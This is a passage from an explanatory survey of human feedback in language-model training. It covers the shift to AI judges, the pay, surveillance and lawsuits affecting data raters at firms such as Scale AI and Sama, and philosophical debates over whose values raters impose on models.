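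Dai and colleagues had both people and GPT-4 compare their models, and they describe the two sets of results as almost consistent. That is fair for safety, where the fitted scores imply that people would choose the final model over the starting one 80 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 82 per cent. For helpfulness, the figures are 89 per cent for people and 80 per cent for GPT-4, so the improvement was noticeably smaller in GPT-4's ratings.

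Since then, several published training methods, including those behind Olmo 3 and OpenAI's safe completions, have moved most of the judging to models and programs. One reason is that raters have limited ability to check facts. Anthropic's raters often preferred replies with web links that didn't work, although their instructions warned them about invented websites. OpenAI generally told its raters to skip tasks they lacked the expertise for. Harder tasks therefore need experts or a program that can verify the answer.

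AI feedback keeps the steps that turn varied judgments into one standard. The model still chooses one of two replies, and a written constitution replaces the raters' guidelines. Instead of selecting raters, the company selects a model to act as the judge. If it uses a single judge for millions of comparisons, any bias in that judge affects all of them, as in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's calculation.

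Human ratings are still in use. Anthropic's system card of September 2026 still lists preference selection among the tasks of the company's crowd workers. Ghafouri and colleagues consider human preferences central to safety training, personalization and evaluation, but accept that this role could shrink.

### What companies disclose

Companies describe the uses of human rating more readily than its scale, so it is hard to say how much remains. Anthropic's statement lists three tasks for crowd workers but doesn't give the number of workers, an agreement rate or the share of comparisons that people made. In 2022 the company published most of these figures, along with its raters' demographics and parts of their instructions.

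Fully open projects such as Olmo 3 release their training data, so outsiders can trace where the preferences came from. For commercial models, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that public sources rarely report whether the same people label harmful material and rank replies, how companies assign tasks, or what raters saw earlier in their shift. Public datasets don't reliably identify individual raters either, so nobody outside the company can tell whether 20 people produced most of the ratings, as they did for Anthropic's early assistant.

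## Investigations of pay and working conditions

AI companies publish so little about their raters that most of what outsiders know about pay and conditions comes from workers, reporters, unions and court papers. These accounts often treat everyone who prepares data for AI as one workforce, but only some of those workers rate a model's answers. An investigation can therefore be accurate about data work in general and still reveal little about the raters used in RLHF.

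### Three kinds of work

The best-known investigation, which TIME magazine published in 2023, concerned workers in Kenya who classified disturbing texts for the outsourcing company Sama for less than $2 an hour. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Kypraiou and colleagues, 2025), a paper whose authors include union organizers, recounts the investigation. OpenAI wanted the labels for a detector of toxic text. Such a label records, for instance, that a passage is violent, rather than which of two answers somebody prefers.

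Other workers compare, score and rewrite a model's answers, which is the work RLHF depends on. Much of this work is done through Outlier, a website run by the American company Scale AI. More than 900,000 freelancers write prompts and rank answers there, according to *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) by noyb, a privacy group in Vienna that has filed complaints against the company. GlobalLogic staff did the same kind of work on Google's Gemini models.

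In a newer part of the industry, companies recruit lawyers, bankers, programmers and scientists to write hard problems and grade the model's reasoning. Mercor and Surge AI are among the main ones. Outlier offers both this expert grading and more general rating.

Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan labeller, outlined wounds in photographs of dead people so that a model could learn to write autopsy reports, according to Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work*, an AFP story from October 2025. Eastern Eye's *AI training under scrutiny as workers flag data scraping and ethical concerns* describes Outlier contractors who had to collect material from social media.

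Raters can also encounter disturbing content. Some of the workers suing Scale AI say they had to talk to a chatbot about how to poison or murder someone. Scale AI told AFP that it warns workers about such topics in advance, lets them stop at any time and offers a support hotline.

### From laboratory to worker

An AI company usually pays an intermediary, which either employs the workers or runs a website where they find tasks. SOMO, a Dutch nonprofit that studies multinational companies, mapped these arrangements in March 2026. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva counts at least 30 intermediaries that supply Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appears to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Almost 500 companies collect or label data for AI.

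SOMO used only public sources, so the list is probably incomplete, and Amazon may lead it partly because more of its suppliers are publicly known. The list covers every kind of data work and doesn't include OpenAI or Anthropic as clients.

Outsourcing companies such as Sama, Appen and Telus Digital typically hire workers to serve a client. Crowdwork platforms such as Clickworker, Mercor and Scale AI offer tasks to a large pool of independent contractors, who get paid only if the client accepts the result. Twenty of the 30 companies have their headquarters in the United States, but much of the work takes place in poorer countries.

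Many intermediaries depend on one or two clients. In Silva's examples, a single client brought in between 14 and 48 per cent of an intermediary's revenue, while the big companies kept several suppliers and could move work between them. Appen relied heavily on a contract with Google. In 2023 its American workers on Google's AI model won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour, after complaints and a campaign with the Alphabet Workers Union. Google ended the contract the next year, when it made up about 30 per cent of Appen's revenue, and Appen cut at least 100 direct employees. Google said it wanted to be more efficient and would use new suppliers. Other workers could easily conclude that Google ended the contract because of the rise, though the order of events doesn't prove it.

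Ownership can have similar effects. When Meta agreed to buy 49 per cent of Scale AI in June 2025, Google stopped working with the company, reportedly to keep its own plans from a competitor. Google had provided about a fifth of Scale AI's income. A month later, Scale AI announced that it would cut 200 employees and 500 subcontractors. It told SOMO that no evidence links Meta's investment to contributors' earnings or opportunities.

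The chain of companies also makes it hard to tell who is responsible for working conditions. In September 2025 GlobalLogic dismissed almost 250 people who worked on Gemini, after several had complained about pay and conditions. GlobalLogic declined to comment, and Google told AFP that GlobalLogic was responsible as the employer. Workers may not know which company they work for. Kenyans on the Remotasks platform did not know that Scale AI owned it, according to an investigation cited in Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*.

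Fairwork, a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, has graded four of SOMO's 30 companies on pay, contracts and other standards. All four scored below 5 out of 10. Two guaranteed the minimum wage, but none guaranteed a living wage. Scale AI called the grading "overly subjective in key areas", and Appen said it had since introduced rates that at least match the local minimum wage.

### What a rating task involves

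Platforms keep their training materials confidential, so the clearest picture of a task comes from combining accounts of different projects. Interns at a large Chinese internet company scored answers for usefulness, truthfulness, relevance and safety. When all the model's answers were poor, the interns often had to write a better one. They also attended meetings where the team agreed on how to apply the standards. In an October 2026 report by the news site Bianet, a communications specialist on an American expert platform, speaking under the pseudonym Victoria, described guidelines that kept changing and team leaders who seldom answered questions.

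The task usually has a time limit, which can affect pay. Victoria's client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and the platform withheld pay for tasks that ran over. Steve McKinney, who worked for Outlier, alleges that Scale AI reduced or refused payment in the same situation. The two rules have quite different effects. Suppose that a platform offers $25 an hour and allows 20 minutes for a task. If it pays only up to the limit, the worker really earns

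25 · min(t, 20) / (t + w)

dollars an hour, where t is the number of minutes spent on the task and w the unpaid minutes spent waiting for it or reading instructions.

| Minutes on task | Unpaid minutes | Hourly pay if the platform pays up to the limit | Hourly pay if late tasks earn nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | $25.00 | $25.00 |
| 20 | 10 | $16.67 | $16.67 |
| 30 | 0 | $16.67 | $0 |
| 30 | 10 | $12.50 | $0 |

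Under either rule, a rater who spends ten extra minutes checking a doubtful claim loses money. Time spent waiting for tasks can matter just as much. After the number of people on Victoria's project tripled, her paid work fell from 20 hours a week to three hours in her last two weeks, while she kept refreshing the page in case a task appeared.

Bonuses can also encourage speed. The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* (2026) reports that Outlier offered $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours, according to interviews by Thomas Le Bonniec of DiPLab, a Paris research group. Someone who worked for 16 of those hours would have under five minutes per task, which is plenty for choosing between two short poems but very little for checking a proof.

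Centrum.cz's *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je* (2026) reports that terms Outlier published in August 2026 provide for monitoring work on some projects with a screenshot about once a minute. Scale AI says that workers opt into the screenshot tool and switch it on themselves.

### What workers tell researchers

Antonio Casilli, a sociologist at the Institut Polytechnique in Paris, interviewed data workers from 30 countries. He found that most were between 18 and 30 and earned little for their level of education. Le Bonniec spent two years studying Outlier and disputes its promise of flexibility: "You work when the platform wants you to and there are tasks available."

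AWU-CWA, a union, and TechEquity, a campaign group, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them at length. They report that problems found in studies of poorer countries are also widespread in the United States. Fairwork's surveys suggest that conditions are still substantially worse in poorer countries, even for workers who do the same tasks for the same client at least as well as workers in richer countries.

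People with a grievance have more reason than other workers to answer a union's survey or a reporter's message. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* is based on contact with more than 200 data workers and interviews with more than 50, nearly all of whom trained language models. Several described work that Outlier never paid for. These interviews are good evidence that non-payment happens, but not of how many of Outlier's workers it affects. Bianet, whose report is mostly critical, notes that some people do well on the expert platforms. But some complaints may go unreported, because people who fear losing access to a platform keep quiet.

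*Machine Decision is Human Decision*, an essay by a writer who signs as blu, brings together several recent studies of Chinese annotators. Wu and colleagues found that companies on the coast send labelling to inland provinces such as Guizhou and Henan, partly because state rules keep training data in the country. Chen describes a workforce that ranges from formal employees to freelancers at home, most of whom are women over 25. Liu compares workers who drew boxes around faces in 2019 with educated interns who rated answers in 2024, some of whom called themselves "cyber-slaves".

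Fu, Lin and Wang studied the meetings where annotators align their standards. Annotators had to raise scores for patriotism and social harmony and lower them for politically sensitive topics. Ratings given under these rules partly reflect state policy, regardless of what the rater thinks of the answer. But Liu found that some trainers had begun to bring their own ethical concerns into the labelling standards.

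### What the press reports about pay

The figures below cover different kinds of work and different years.

| Work | Place | Reported pay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Meta's AI systems at Sama, 2026 | Kenya | About $230 a month before tax | Arends |
| Labelling on five platforms | Colombia | 5 to 25 cents a task | Dawn |
| Checking posts for Meta through Appen | Brazil | $3.50 for each completed hour | Dias |
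| Improving Google's model through Appen | United States | $10, later $14.50 an hour | Silva |
| Expert tasks on Outlier | Various | $30 to $50 an hour | Dawn |

The Kenyan figure comes from a worker called Grace in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026). She worked from ten at night to six in the morning, and earned about $1.30 an hour if she worked 22 shifts a month. Sama's software tracked her attendance, and Meta's software tracked her productivity and bathroom breaks. In April 2026 Sama announced that it would lay off more than 1,000 people in Nairobi after Meta ended its contract. Grace and some of her colleagues link this to a Swedish newspaper's report about intimate recordings from Meta's smart glasses. Neither Meta nor Sama replied to Arends's questions before publication.

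Skill explains part of the gap between $1.30 and $50, so the table can't show how much depends on location alone. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) describes a project that gives a cleaner comparison, because the work was the same everywhere. The project paid Americans $25, Brazilians $9, and Indians, Filipinos and Mexicans $7 for ten photographs and ten short videos of their identity documents. However, this work was data collection, not rating.

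Companies dispute some of the lowest figures. AFP reports that Remotasks paid around one cent for tasks that could take hours, while Scale AI says it pays at least the minimum wage wherever it operates. These claims can't both be true of the same tasks, and outsiders can't tell how common such tasks were without payment records. Anthropic told AFP that it requires its suppliers to pay data labellers at least $16 an hour, which would rule out most of the rates in the table.

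Demand for experts has made some intermediaries very large. Mercor's revenue reached an annual rate of about $2 billion by June 2026, up from $760 million four months earlier, according to Bianet. Mercor interviews applicants with an AI avatar and says it accepts 1 to 2 per cent of them. Higher pay doesn't bring job security. The Russian company Yandex pays its experts less than Mercor but has a reputation for steadier work. Even so, a Yandex consultant told Bianet that he and 29 colleagues learned by email that their two-year project was over.

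### Lawsuits over contractor status

McKinney sued Scale AI in San Francisco in December 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Surge AI is latest San Francisco startup accused of misclassifying its workers* reports his claims that the company promised him $25 an hour, paid only a fraction of that, and removed workers from an internal chat when they questioned their pay. New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025) gives the promised rate as $25 to $40.

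His central claim is that Scale AI wrongly treated its workers as independent contractors. California presumes that a worker is an employee, with a right to the minimum wage, overtime and breaks, unless the company proves all three parts of what lawyers call the ABC test:

- the company does not control how the worker does the job;
- the work lies outside the company's usual business;
- the worker has an independent business of the same kind.

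McKinney alleged that Scale AI took periodic screenshots, cut pay when tasks ran past its time estimates and moved people to lower-paid projects without notice. If so, Scale AI would struggle to argue that the workers were free of its control. The second condition, that the work falls outside the company's usual business, is difficult for a data company to meet in any case, because it sells labelled and rated data.

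Scale AI disputed the claims but agreed to pay $12.5 million, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, a post by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents employees. The court gave preliminary approval to the settlement, which covers people who did this work while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. King & Siegel take the payment as a sign that Scale AI would have struggled to pass the ABC test. That is plausible, but companies also settle to avoid the cost of a trial. Scale AI admitted no liability, and the settlement does not decide whether raters are employees.

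Bianet says the same settlement also covers psychological harm from disturbing content, but King & Siegel place that complaint in a separate suit, which Outlier workers filed in January 2025.

The US Department of Labor also investigated Scale AI. It ended the investigation in May 2025, and the company was "pleased with the update" (Babu, 2025, *US Department of Labor closes investigation into Scale AI*). On the same day, a former employee, Chloe Agape, filed another suit alleging wage theft, according to Gazetteer SF.

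Surge AI faces similar accusations. Dominique DonJuan Cavalier II, represented by the same law firm as McKinney, sued the company in May 2025. He alleges that it made annotators train without pay and set nearly impossible time limits, then docked their pay for exceeding them. Surge AI did not respond to the Los Angeles Times. Bianet described the claims as still pending in October 2026. Morse (2026) reported in July on another proposed class action in California, which accuses a company that recruits AI trainers of misclassifying thousands of college students and others.

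The claims in these suits about time limits and unpaid work match each other and what workers tell reporters. But the accounts aren't fully independent, because the same law firm brought the first suits against both companies and lawyers draft complaints to fit the legal test.

### Complaints over tracking

On 27 October 2026, noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. It filed two with the regulator in Austria and one each with the regulators in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Rijo (2026) explains in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* that no single regulator takes the lead because Scale AI has no main office in the EU.

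The complaints concern advertising and analytics trackers, repeated face scans and unanswered requests for personal data. Up to 19 trackers allegedly followed people as they worked on Outlier, and some recorded keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab found that someone could use the resulting file to rebuild a whole work session as a video. The trackers included ones from Facebook, TikTok and LinkedIn, according to noyb. Four workers asked for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026 and, according to the complaints, none got an answer.

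Scale AI called the claims "unfounded and inaccurate". In The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, the company says it discloses its practices, obtains workers' consent and doesn't sell their personal data. It says it uses the tools to check identities, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people correctly.

Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* allows the company and its contractor Persona to scan workers' faces and identity documents at sign-up and "at regular intervals thereafter". The two sides therefore mainly dispute whether the checks are lawful, and whether workers can freely consent to something they must accept in order to earn money. Regulators can test the claim about trackers by examining the data that Outlier's pages send. As Centrum.cz points out, proof that data reached Facebook or TikTok would not show that either company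 used it to target advertising.

No regulator had found any wrongdoing by 3 November 2026, according to Popular AI (2026), in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*.

Such monitoring puts workers' personal data at risk. A security breach exposed Mercor workers' recorded job interviews, facial data and screenshots of their computers, and several class actions followed in April 2026.

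### A workforce nobody has counted

Nobody has a reliable count of the people who rate model outputs. *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), a report from the German development agency GIZ, puts the number of data workers in the millions. News stories often cite a World Bank estimate of 154 to 435 million people, but that covers all online gig work, including design and software. Outlier's figure of 900,000 covers one platform and doesn't show how many people are active at any time or how many rate answers.

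Estimates of the money involved are also uncertain. One market research firm valued data labelling at $3.8 billion in 2024, while another valued data annotation and labelling at $1.2 billion for the same year.

Confidentiality agreements are a large part of why pay and working conditions are hard to investigate. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan labeller in Colombia, says that one platform failed to pay her about $900 for three months' work, but she can't name it because of the agreement she signed. Dias got her information by joining the online groups where workers help each other with tasks, although Appen's terms forbid workers to discuss confidential information there. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes reporters who tracked job advertisements over time because the companies wouldn't disclose their hiring.

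Even a platform's own records may be wrong about who does the rating. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found a black market in European accounts on AI training platforms, including Outlier. If a buyer in another country uses one, the platform may attribute the buyer's ratings to the registered owner. A company that balances its raters by country could then get a different mix than it planned.

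Workers' organizations provide some of the most detailed information on pay and conditions, though they are also campaigning to change them. The Data Labelers Association in Nairobi, which had about 800 members by October 2025, has called for employment contracts, equitable pay, breaks and psychological support for people who see harmful material. The African Content Moderators Union started in Nairobi in 2023, and a global alliance of moderators' unions, with workers from nine countries, followed in 2025, according to the newsletter AI for Social Impact. In Dublin, workers at Covalen, which provides AI training and other services for Meta, went on strike in January 2026 for union recognition and better pay.

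### Do pay and time limits change the model?

No published study seems to have tested whether raters' pay or time limits change a trained model's behaviour. The nearest evidence is Dias's research on Brazilians who checked posts and advertisements for Meta through Appen. They had to evaluate 40 posts an hour, including posts about politics and severe floods. Pressed for time and without adequate guidelines, workers often asked ChatGPT to help classify the posts. Her account shows that time pressure can change how people produce labels, though these labels were used to moderate content, not to train a chatbot. If people rating chatbot answers also asked ChatGPT for help, a company could be using AI feedback without knowing it.

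The effect of haste on variety would depend on the kind of mistakes it causes. Random errors would make the model slightly less narrow. For example, if 80 per cent of careful raters prefer one of two replies, and a short time limit makes 30 per cent of ratings random, the recorded split becomes 71 to 29. With two replies that start out equally likely and β at 0.1, the best policy would then give the less popular reply about once in 7,700 attempts instead of once in a million.

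A shortcut shared by many raters would have the opposite effect. If 30 per cent of raters picked the longer reply to save time and the rest, judging carefully, split evenly, the recorded preferences would favour the longer reply by 65 to 35. By the same calculation, the model would then give the shorter reply only about once in 490 attempts.

A company could find out which happens by randomly assigning raters to short or long time limits, having both groups compare the same answers, and training a separate model on each group's ratings. Varying the pay rule in the same way would show whether pay has an effect separate from that of time limits. Platforms that time every task already have some of the data needed for a simpler check of whether the same rater chooses differently when working faster.

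## Arguments about who decides what models say

Philosophers, media theorists and AI safety researchers disagree about who ought to influence what a model says. Varying raters' pay and time limits could show what influences a model, but it would not settle that question. Several of the arguments do, however, rest on testable factual claims.

### Does a base model blend freely?

The critics' case against human feedback has three premises:

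1. A base model can produce anything that lies between the patterns in its data.
2. Human feedback replaces this continuous range with a few approved kinds of output.
3. Replacing a continuous range with a few kinds of output restricts expression.

If all three are true, human feedback restricts expression.

Much of the first premise's appeal comes from the latent spaces of image generators. Schaerf (2025), in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, lists four properties that people tend to assume such a space has. Every point gives a sensible picture (density), neighbouring points give similar pictures (smoothness), points between two pictures give mixtures of them (organization), and the point largely determines how the picture looks (relevance). These assumptions come from two older kinds of generator, generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders, which build a whole picture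 from one list of numbers.

Schaerf could not find a space with all four properties in diffusion models. The random noise from which a picture starts is dense, but a short move through it leads to a completely different picture, and the noise affects only the composition. The numbers that represent the prompt vary fairly smoothly, yet a point between a dog and an astronomer riding a horse produced the interior of a room. In another experiment, she generated two pictures in parallel and copied the second picture's internal state into the first, one layer at a time. Some layers controlled the layout, others the content, and others the surface detail and colour, but no single layer determined the whole picture.

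Her ratings of these spaces are rough because they rest partly on a few example pictures. But the gaps she describes come from how the models are built, and her explanation doesn't involve human raters. So some generators do not blend freely even before human feedback.

When critics discuss chatbots, they mostly mean blending in the looser sense. In that sense, the premise leaves out how strongly a base model already favours some outputs. Coyne notes that a model with no further training tends to reproduce the patterns in its data, including harmful and biased ones. A model can therefore pick up norms that nobody approved. In 2016, long before chatbots had raters, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that word vectors learned from ordinary text completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

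Some media theorists go further and argue that every model draws its output from a restricted region of language. A model represents words as points, and a point close to some words is far from others, so any text makes some continuations likely and others unlikely. Feedback moves these regions, but so do the choice of training data, the provider's hidden instructions and the user's prompt. Restrictions in the data can be the hardest to notice. If a developer removes every text about a war, the model will produce little about it instead of refusing to discuss it.

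The second premise is partly true, as the experiments on variety and refusals show. But other stages of training also narrow models, and a different reward can favour partial answers. It is unclear from the third premise whose expression is at stake. A model that never writes free verse doesn't stop anyone else from writing it. People who rely on the model to put their thoughts into words could lose something, and so could readers who meet the same few styles everywhere. How much they lose depends on how many people use the same model and whether it will write differently when asked.

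A model's outputs are unevenly distributed both before and after training on human feedback, but the distribution is usually narrower afterwards. Far fewer people influence this second distribution than the first, so the dispute is more about who has authority over what models say than about freedom.

### An "ought" on top of an "is"

In *Desired behaviors*, Schwerzmann and Campolo (2025) accept that base models have norms of their own, in the form of statistical patterns in the data. They call this an "is" normativity. Alignment, the effort to make models behave in line with human intentions and values, adds an "ought" normativity, which steers models away from undesired behaviour.

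In the formula for the best policy under RLHF, the starting probability is almost literally the "is" and the factor exp(r/β) is the "ought". β sets how much extra reward is needed to offset a low starting probability. If the starting model gives a reply once in 1,000 attempts, that reply's reward has to be higher than every other reply's by about 0.69 when β is 0.1, or about 6.9 when β is 1, for it to make up half of all answers.

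Schwerzmann and Campolo conclude from this description that alignment treats the gap between what a model does and what people expect as a problem of control. They argue that this focus weakens people's ability to make more substantive ethical judgments and to decide politically how to live with AI. For instance, a company might ask how to make a chatbot comfort lonely teenagers safely, without anyone asking whether it should comfort them at all.

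Schwerzmann and Campolo's description is convincing, but their claim that control weakens politics depends on how people respond, and control could instead strengthen it. A written rule about what a model should say gives people something to argue over, which statistical patterns in web text do not. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) reviews a growing literature on democratic control within alignment research. It partly supports Schwerzmann and Campolo, though, because it argues that public input should extend beyond supplying data to the infrastructure, objectives and design choices behind a system. People who may only vote on how a chatbot answers have no say in whether a school or a court should use it.

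### Whose judgment a rating expresses

A model can give good answers and still lack legitimacy. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) uses social media as a precedent. The platforms were useful, but the public came to question why a few firms should set the terms for visibility and speech online. The paper uses a sociological idea of legitimacy, in which an authority is legitimate if people believe that it and its procedures are proper. Legitimacy in this sense can be measured, but a company could also raise it through good publicity, without giving anyone more influence.

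Coyne describes three roles raters could play, each giving designers a different reason to heed their judgments. If raters extend the designers' judgment, their ratings serve only to copy the designers' views, so the designers can overrule them whenever they disagree. If raters provide evidence, surprising ratings give designers a reason to change their minds. If raters have authority, their decision gives designers a reason to act even when the designers remain unconvinced. Each role calls for a different way of collecting ratings.

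| Role of the raters | Whom to recruit | A suitable question | How to check ratings | How to combine votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | Which reply best fits company policy? | Comparison with the designers' own answers, or agreement between raters | Majority |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement between raters | Majority |
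| Evidence about a community's views | Usually a representative sample | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither test fits | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to write this? | Neither test fits | Depends on what is fair |

Agreement is a poor test in the last two rows because raters may really disagree there. Coyne calls it self-defeat when a company that wants to know what the public finds offensive drops raters who disagree with its staff.

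Keeping the percentages is also harder than it looks from the table, because training with a small β can turn even a modest majority in the reward model into near-certainty. A pipeline meant to reflect a community's views therefore needs a suitable training objective as well as suitable raters.

Coyne finds all three roles in published work, often mixed. The InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", which is extension. Bai and colleagues gave Anthropic's raters freedom, which Coyne reads as treating their judgments as evidence, although the researchers also discussed hard cases with them in a chat channel. The clearest example of authority is jury learning, in which groups of people determine a classifier's verdict, but even there the developer chooses the groups and their proportions.

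One objection is that raters can't have authority over a company that hires, instructs and pays them. Coyne answers that governments also create independent agencies and then don't interfere with them. But such agencies usually have legal protections, whereas a platform can remove a rater from a project without notice. The comparison works only if the company binds itself in advance to accept results it dislikes, and Coyne acknowledges that companies seldom explicitly consent to this.

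He also warns of what he calls "responsibility laundering". A company might present its ratings as the judgment of experts or the public while its own staff select the raters, write the rules and settle the hard cases. If the model then caused harm, people who had little control would seem partly responsible.

These arguments don't imply that every rating should be democratic. Coyne would let companies decide whether their chatbot sounds excited or neutral, since it is their product and their reputation. He would have knowledgeable raters judge medication doses, use a community's views to judge offensiveness, and give a representative body real authority over whether a model should take a position on a political controversy. Somebody still has to decide which category a question belongs in, and in some places it is politically controversial whether a reply about vaccines needs an expert or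 a representative sample.

### Whether "helpful, harmless, honest" means anything definite

Many developers describe their goal as a model that is helpful, harmless and honest. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, trace the phrase to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, who chose the three words partly because they were simple and memorable. The objection is roughly that developers leave the words undefined, raters interpret them differently, and training then combines the interpretations into one score. People who are told that the finished model is "harmless" therefore can't tell which standard it meets.

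Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues use "harmless" as their main example. In Anthropic's work on AI feedback, as in its early human ratings, a harmful reply could win a comparison if the other reply was worse. Anthropic also asked the judging model which reply a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would more likely give. A polite reply can still do harm, for example by giving friendly but false reassurance about a symptom, and an ethical reply sometimes has to be blunt. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wu and Aji in which people rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

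They also argue that raters would miss some harms even if the definitions were perfect, because raters judge isolated replies and many harms depend on how people use a system. One letter of reference that favours applicants from wealthy schools may look fine, but thousands with the same slant could change who gets hired, and no rater would see them together.

In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) criticise the word "alignment" as an "empty signifier", the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's term for a word without a fixed meaning that different groups fill with their own. Almost everyone can support "alignment with human values" as long as nobody says which humans or which values. Once a company writes guidelines and hires raters, it has to decide both, whether or not it says so.

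One proposal is for developers to state two choices openly. The first is whether raters judge quality in general or named traits such as honesty. The second is whether the definitions are prescriptive, with detailed guidelines that aim at a single interpretation, or descriptive, with raters free to apply their own. Google's LaMDA project was mostly prescriptive about safety, which it defined by objectives derived from the company's own principles. Anthropic's early ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness were mostly descriptive.

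This distinction answers part of the charge of vagueness. Leaving a word undefined is useful when a company wants to learn how people's standards differ, though it is a defect when the company wants one consistent standard. Projects go wrong when they collect descriptive ratings and then treat disagreement as noise. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues cite as an example an early OpenAI paper that called judgments of summaries subjective and then discussed averaging out the "noise" in them. The example is a little unfair, because the same sentence in OpenAI's paper says that averaging would not resolve all the difficulties.

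The three goals can also conflict. Helping one person write a persuasive letter to an elderly relative may harm the relative. The goals can still be coherent, as a road policy can be when it balances speed and safety, but somebody has to decide how much each goal counts. Coyne points out that any single reward score already contains such a decision. Askell and colleagues said that whoever deploys a model must take responsibility for how alignment is defined. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues think that later work, which left the definitions to crowd workers, neglected this responsibility.

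### The case for different perspectives

If no single standard is obviously right, having raters who disagree might help. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024) argue for this in a paper about whose culture, values and perspectives RLHF should reflect. Their argument is partly ethical, since a uniform group of raters can overlook everyone else's values, and partly about knowledge.

The epistemic argument has three parts. Knowledge is often spread across a group, so a company that asks only its top managers about its weaknesses will miss what other staff know. Comparing viewpoints exposes assumptions that people who share a viewpoint don't notice. People's social positions also affect what they notice. In primatology, for example, explanations of social hierarchy focused on male animals until more women entered the field and drew attention to the active role of females.

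González Barman and colleagues conclude that individual raters needn't be balanced, because a balanced model could come from many raters who each have a clear position. Their conclusion goes against the common practice of training raters towards one interpretation.

They also consider the objection that the results won't be objective if raters' moral values influence them. Their reply draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who distinguishes eight senses of objectivity. The objection succeeds only if objectivity means the complete absence of moral values, and they think objectivity should instead be understood as a basis for trust, which a process can earn in several ways. That reply is good for contested questions, but for a question about a medication dose, adding raters with different values is unlikely to help unless some of them know more about medicine.

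A bigger difficulty is that raters in ordinary RLHF usually don't see or reply to each other's reasons, so the process lacks the discussion that makes disagreement productive in science. Suppose 30 of 100 raters recognize a stereotype in one of two replies and choose the other, while the other 70 miss it and choose the stereotyped reply. A discussion might persuade the 70, but the reward model is trained only on the votes, and a small β can then make the minority's choice very rare. Recruiting varied raters is therefore not enough unless the procedure lets a minority explain itself or gives its votes separate weight.

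A written constitution can more easily include discussion. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gathered suggestions from about 1,000 people through an online deliberation platform and reduced them to 75 principles. About half of this public constitution overlapped with the company's own. It put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. The model trained on it performed about as well on benchmarks as the one trained on the company's constitution, and was less biased.

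*Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that a constitution is also easier for the public to understand and debate than the "opaque choices" of crowd workers. That is true of the constitution's text, but how a model applies a principle such as impartiality to a particular reply can be as opaque as a rater's choice.

Neither RLHF nor a constitution is democratic in itself. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) points out that both are ways of putting norms into a model, not of choosing them, so they work equally well with norms from experts or from the public. The paper also warns that a procedure can be democratic in name only. How democratic Anthropic's experiment was depends a great deal on who reduced the suggestions to 75, and how.

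### Norms without a visible author

In *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lodoen and Orchard (2025) focus more on how users absorb norms than on how companies choose them. They use Ian Bogost's idea of procedural rhetoric, which is persuasion through rules and processes instead of words or pictures. For instance, a form with only two boxes for gender implies that there are only two genders.

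Lodoen and Orchard argue that raters' choices help determine which wording a chatbot treats as natural. Users see the wording but not the raters, so it seems to have no author or motive. Each use then reinforces the impression that this is how people ought to write. Lodoen and Orchard conclude that a chatbot's replies amount to arguments for "correct" language that nobody visibly makes. They worry most about students, who may adopt perspectives and a voice that aren't theirs and gradually lose the ability to develop ideas in their own words.

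Dictionaries, spellcheckers and school grammars also set a standard whose authors most people couldn't name, so hidden authorship isn't new. A base model would have a hidden standard too, inherited from whoever wrote most of the web. But RLHF lets a company change the standard deliberately, for all its users at once and without telling them.

The argument is theoretical, and its last step needs evidence. Researchers could give groups of students chatbots with the same base model but different post-training, then compare what the students later write without help. If each group's writing drifted towards its chatbot's style, the persuasion would be real; otherwise, the effect would be limited to the texts the chatbot produced.

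### Giving up a predictable distribution

Some AI safety researchers object to RLHF for almost the opposite reason. The critics above want to know whose values a model picks up, while these researchers would prefer, for some purposes, a model that only predicts. Their argument has these premises:

1. A base model estimates how text in the world continues, so its outputs stay close to what people really write.
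2. Users can direct it by choosing the opening text, without changing what it has learned.
3. RLHF changes the estimates themselves, and making one trait more likely can alter others that nobody meant to change.

On this view, RLHF removes a useful safety property, because a model trained to be polite no longer predicts the world. It doesn't even predict a politer version of the world, since politeness is connected with so much else.

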